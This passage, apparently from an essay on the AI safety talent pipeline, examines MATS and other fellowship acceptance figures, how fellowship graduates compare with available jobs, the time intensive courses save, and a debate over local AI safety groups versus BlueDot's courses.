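| Track | Applicants | Offers | Applicants per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 16 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 19 |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 19 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 26 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 46 |
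| All tracks | 2,203 | 126 | 17 |

The tracks add up to more than the totals because people could apply to several.

MATS had seventeen applicants per offer, but those it turned away were not necessarily all suitable. It rejected 1,399 applicants before they could apply to particular mentors, partly to keep the number down to what the mentors could review. Mentors ranked 189 of the remaining 804. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list. The waiting list is better evidence of a shortage of places, because mentors had considered these people and were willing to rank them. By that measure, one suitable person was left waiting for every two who received an offer. The true number of suitable people without a place is probably higher, because the earlier stages must have removed some good candidates too.

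Acceptance rates at other programmes vary widely. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) reports that one round of SPAR, which matches people with research mentors, accepted about 18% of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions unpublished figures suggesting that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3%.

The rates are low partly because people apply to many programmes. If everyone applied to ten programmes, and each received 17 applications per place, there might be fewer than two people for each place overall. yeedrag recommends applying to about five projects within SPAR alone.

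Fellowships also move the queue to a later stage, when fellows look for jobs or funding. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. That is at least as many as BlueDot thought were working full-time in the whole field in late 2025. If 80% of the fellows stayed in the field, as MATS reports for its own, they would need 1,600 to 2,000 jobs or funded projects. The real number is probably lower, since other fellowships may keep fewer people in the field and some fellows already have jobs in it.

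Individual jobs also attract many applications. One organisation in *New talent is coming to AI safety* received 670 for a single post on special projects. Recruiters complained of applications written by AI and of CVs that matched the job description too closely to be genuine. But one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready to advance immediately. Other organisations left posts open for months rather than hire the wrong person.

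The evidence therefore does not point to a simple shortage of people or places. Some fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and organisations may receive hundreds of applications for general roles without finding anyone they consider suitable. Better ways of judging candidates might help, whereas more introductory courses would mainly give employers more applications to read.

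### How much time a faster course saves

Taking the intensive version of AGI Strategy saves about four weeks, but the next steps take much longer. MATS set a deadline of 6 September 2026 for its fellowship running from 19 January to 10 April 2027. A successful applicant therefore waits more than four months to start and finishes seven months after the deadline. Completing the introductory course four weeks sooner changes this timetable only if it lets someone apply for an earlier round.

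Shorter courses may help people who discover AI safety shortly before an application deadline. Someone who hears about the field in early August could take two intensive courses and still apply by September, while someone taking AGI Strategy part-time might miss the deadline and have to wait for the next round. Short courses also leave more time for applications. yeedrag spent 22 hours, almost the length of AGI Strategy, applying to MATS and did not receive an offer.

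Saving a month matters more for people who don't need a fellowship. A chief of staff might start work four weeks earlier after an intensive course if her employer only needs to be satisfied that she understands AI risk. But those four weeks would seem small next to a hiring process like the one that lasted eight months.

Some employers interviewed for MATS thought three-month fellowship projects were too short to show whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week work trials to identify good candidates. These would let employers assess four or five times as many people, but would produce less research and leave little time for training.

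### The case for local courses

In 2025 an organiser of an AI safety group in Hungary criticised a common response to people who wanted to start their own courses: "Why not just send people to Bluedot?" He thought this discouraged useful projects, even though BlueDot was right for most newcomers who had no good local group.

In March 2025 BlueDot was accepting 28% of applicants to its twelve-week alignment course and 47% to its governance course, compared with 60 to 70% for its five-day introduction. Some people who had been rejected by BlueDot or had missed its deadlines took the Hungarian group's online course instead. Jones told the organiser that promising people whom BlueDot rejected were often just bad at written applications, and that some got in on their third or fourth attempt.

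The organiser also thought local groups could do things BlueDot could not. They could give advice about jobs in a particular city, and a young person might be more willing to take AI safety seriously if a friend introduced them to it. Those who ran the groups learned to manage projects, which he considered valuable in a field short of managers. Some groups later produced new organisations, such as ML4Good, which came out of a student group in France.

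The organiser accepted that jobs at established organisations were very hard to get, and suggested that enterprising people might do better to start something themselves. His argument therefore does not depend on there being enough jobs for everyone who takes a course. But a few successful examples cannot show how many groups produce nothing lasting, and the argument applies mainly to the organisers, since their students would still have to find work.

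He had some sympathy with the objection that advanced AI might arrive too soon for new groups to be worth building, but he expected experienced organisers to switch from recruitment to other tasks, such as communicating with the public or helping organisations coordinate. They could do that only if they had already built up knowledge and a reputation.

One reader, a researcher, pointed out that most AI safety work is not tied to a place, and thought people should look for important gaps in the field before copying an existing organisation in another city. He also said he recommended BlueDot's free curriculum to newcomers far more often than the course. Another reader, who had run a regional group and facilitated for BlueDot, thought quality mattered more than numbers. He expected local groups to compete best at leading universities and in cities such as London, Washington and Brussels.

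BlueDot's Erwan replied that he agreed with much of the article. He thought it was a mistake to avoid a project because someone else was already doing it, and described BlueDot as a tiny team doing one narrow thing. He wrote that Adidas and Puma had made each other better and that BlueDot would benefit from a similar rival. He advised people to look for problems in how the field finds and trains its workers, and to start fixing them without waiting for permission.

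Another reader asked whether money given to local groups produced more research than money given to BlueDot. The organiser doubted that anyone had examined this rigorously. AI Safety Collab's costs were certainly lower, since its volunteers had taught about 400 people for little more than the price of a Zoom account, but nobody had counted how many of those people went on to work in the field.
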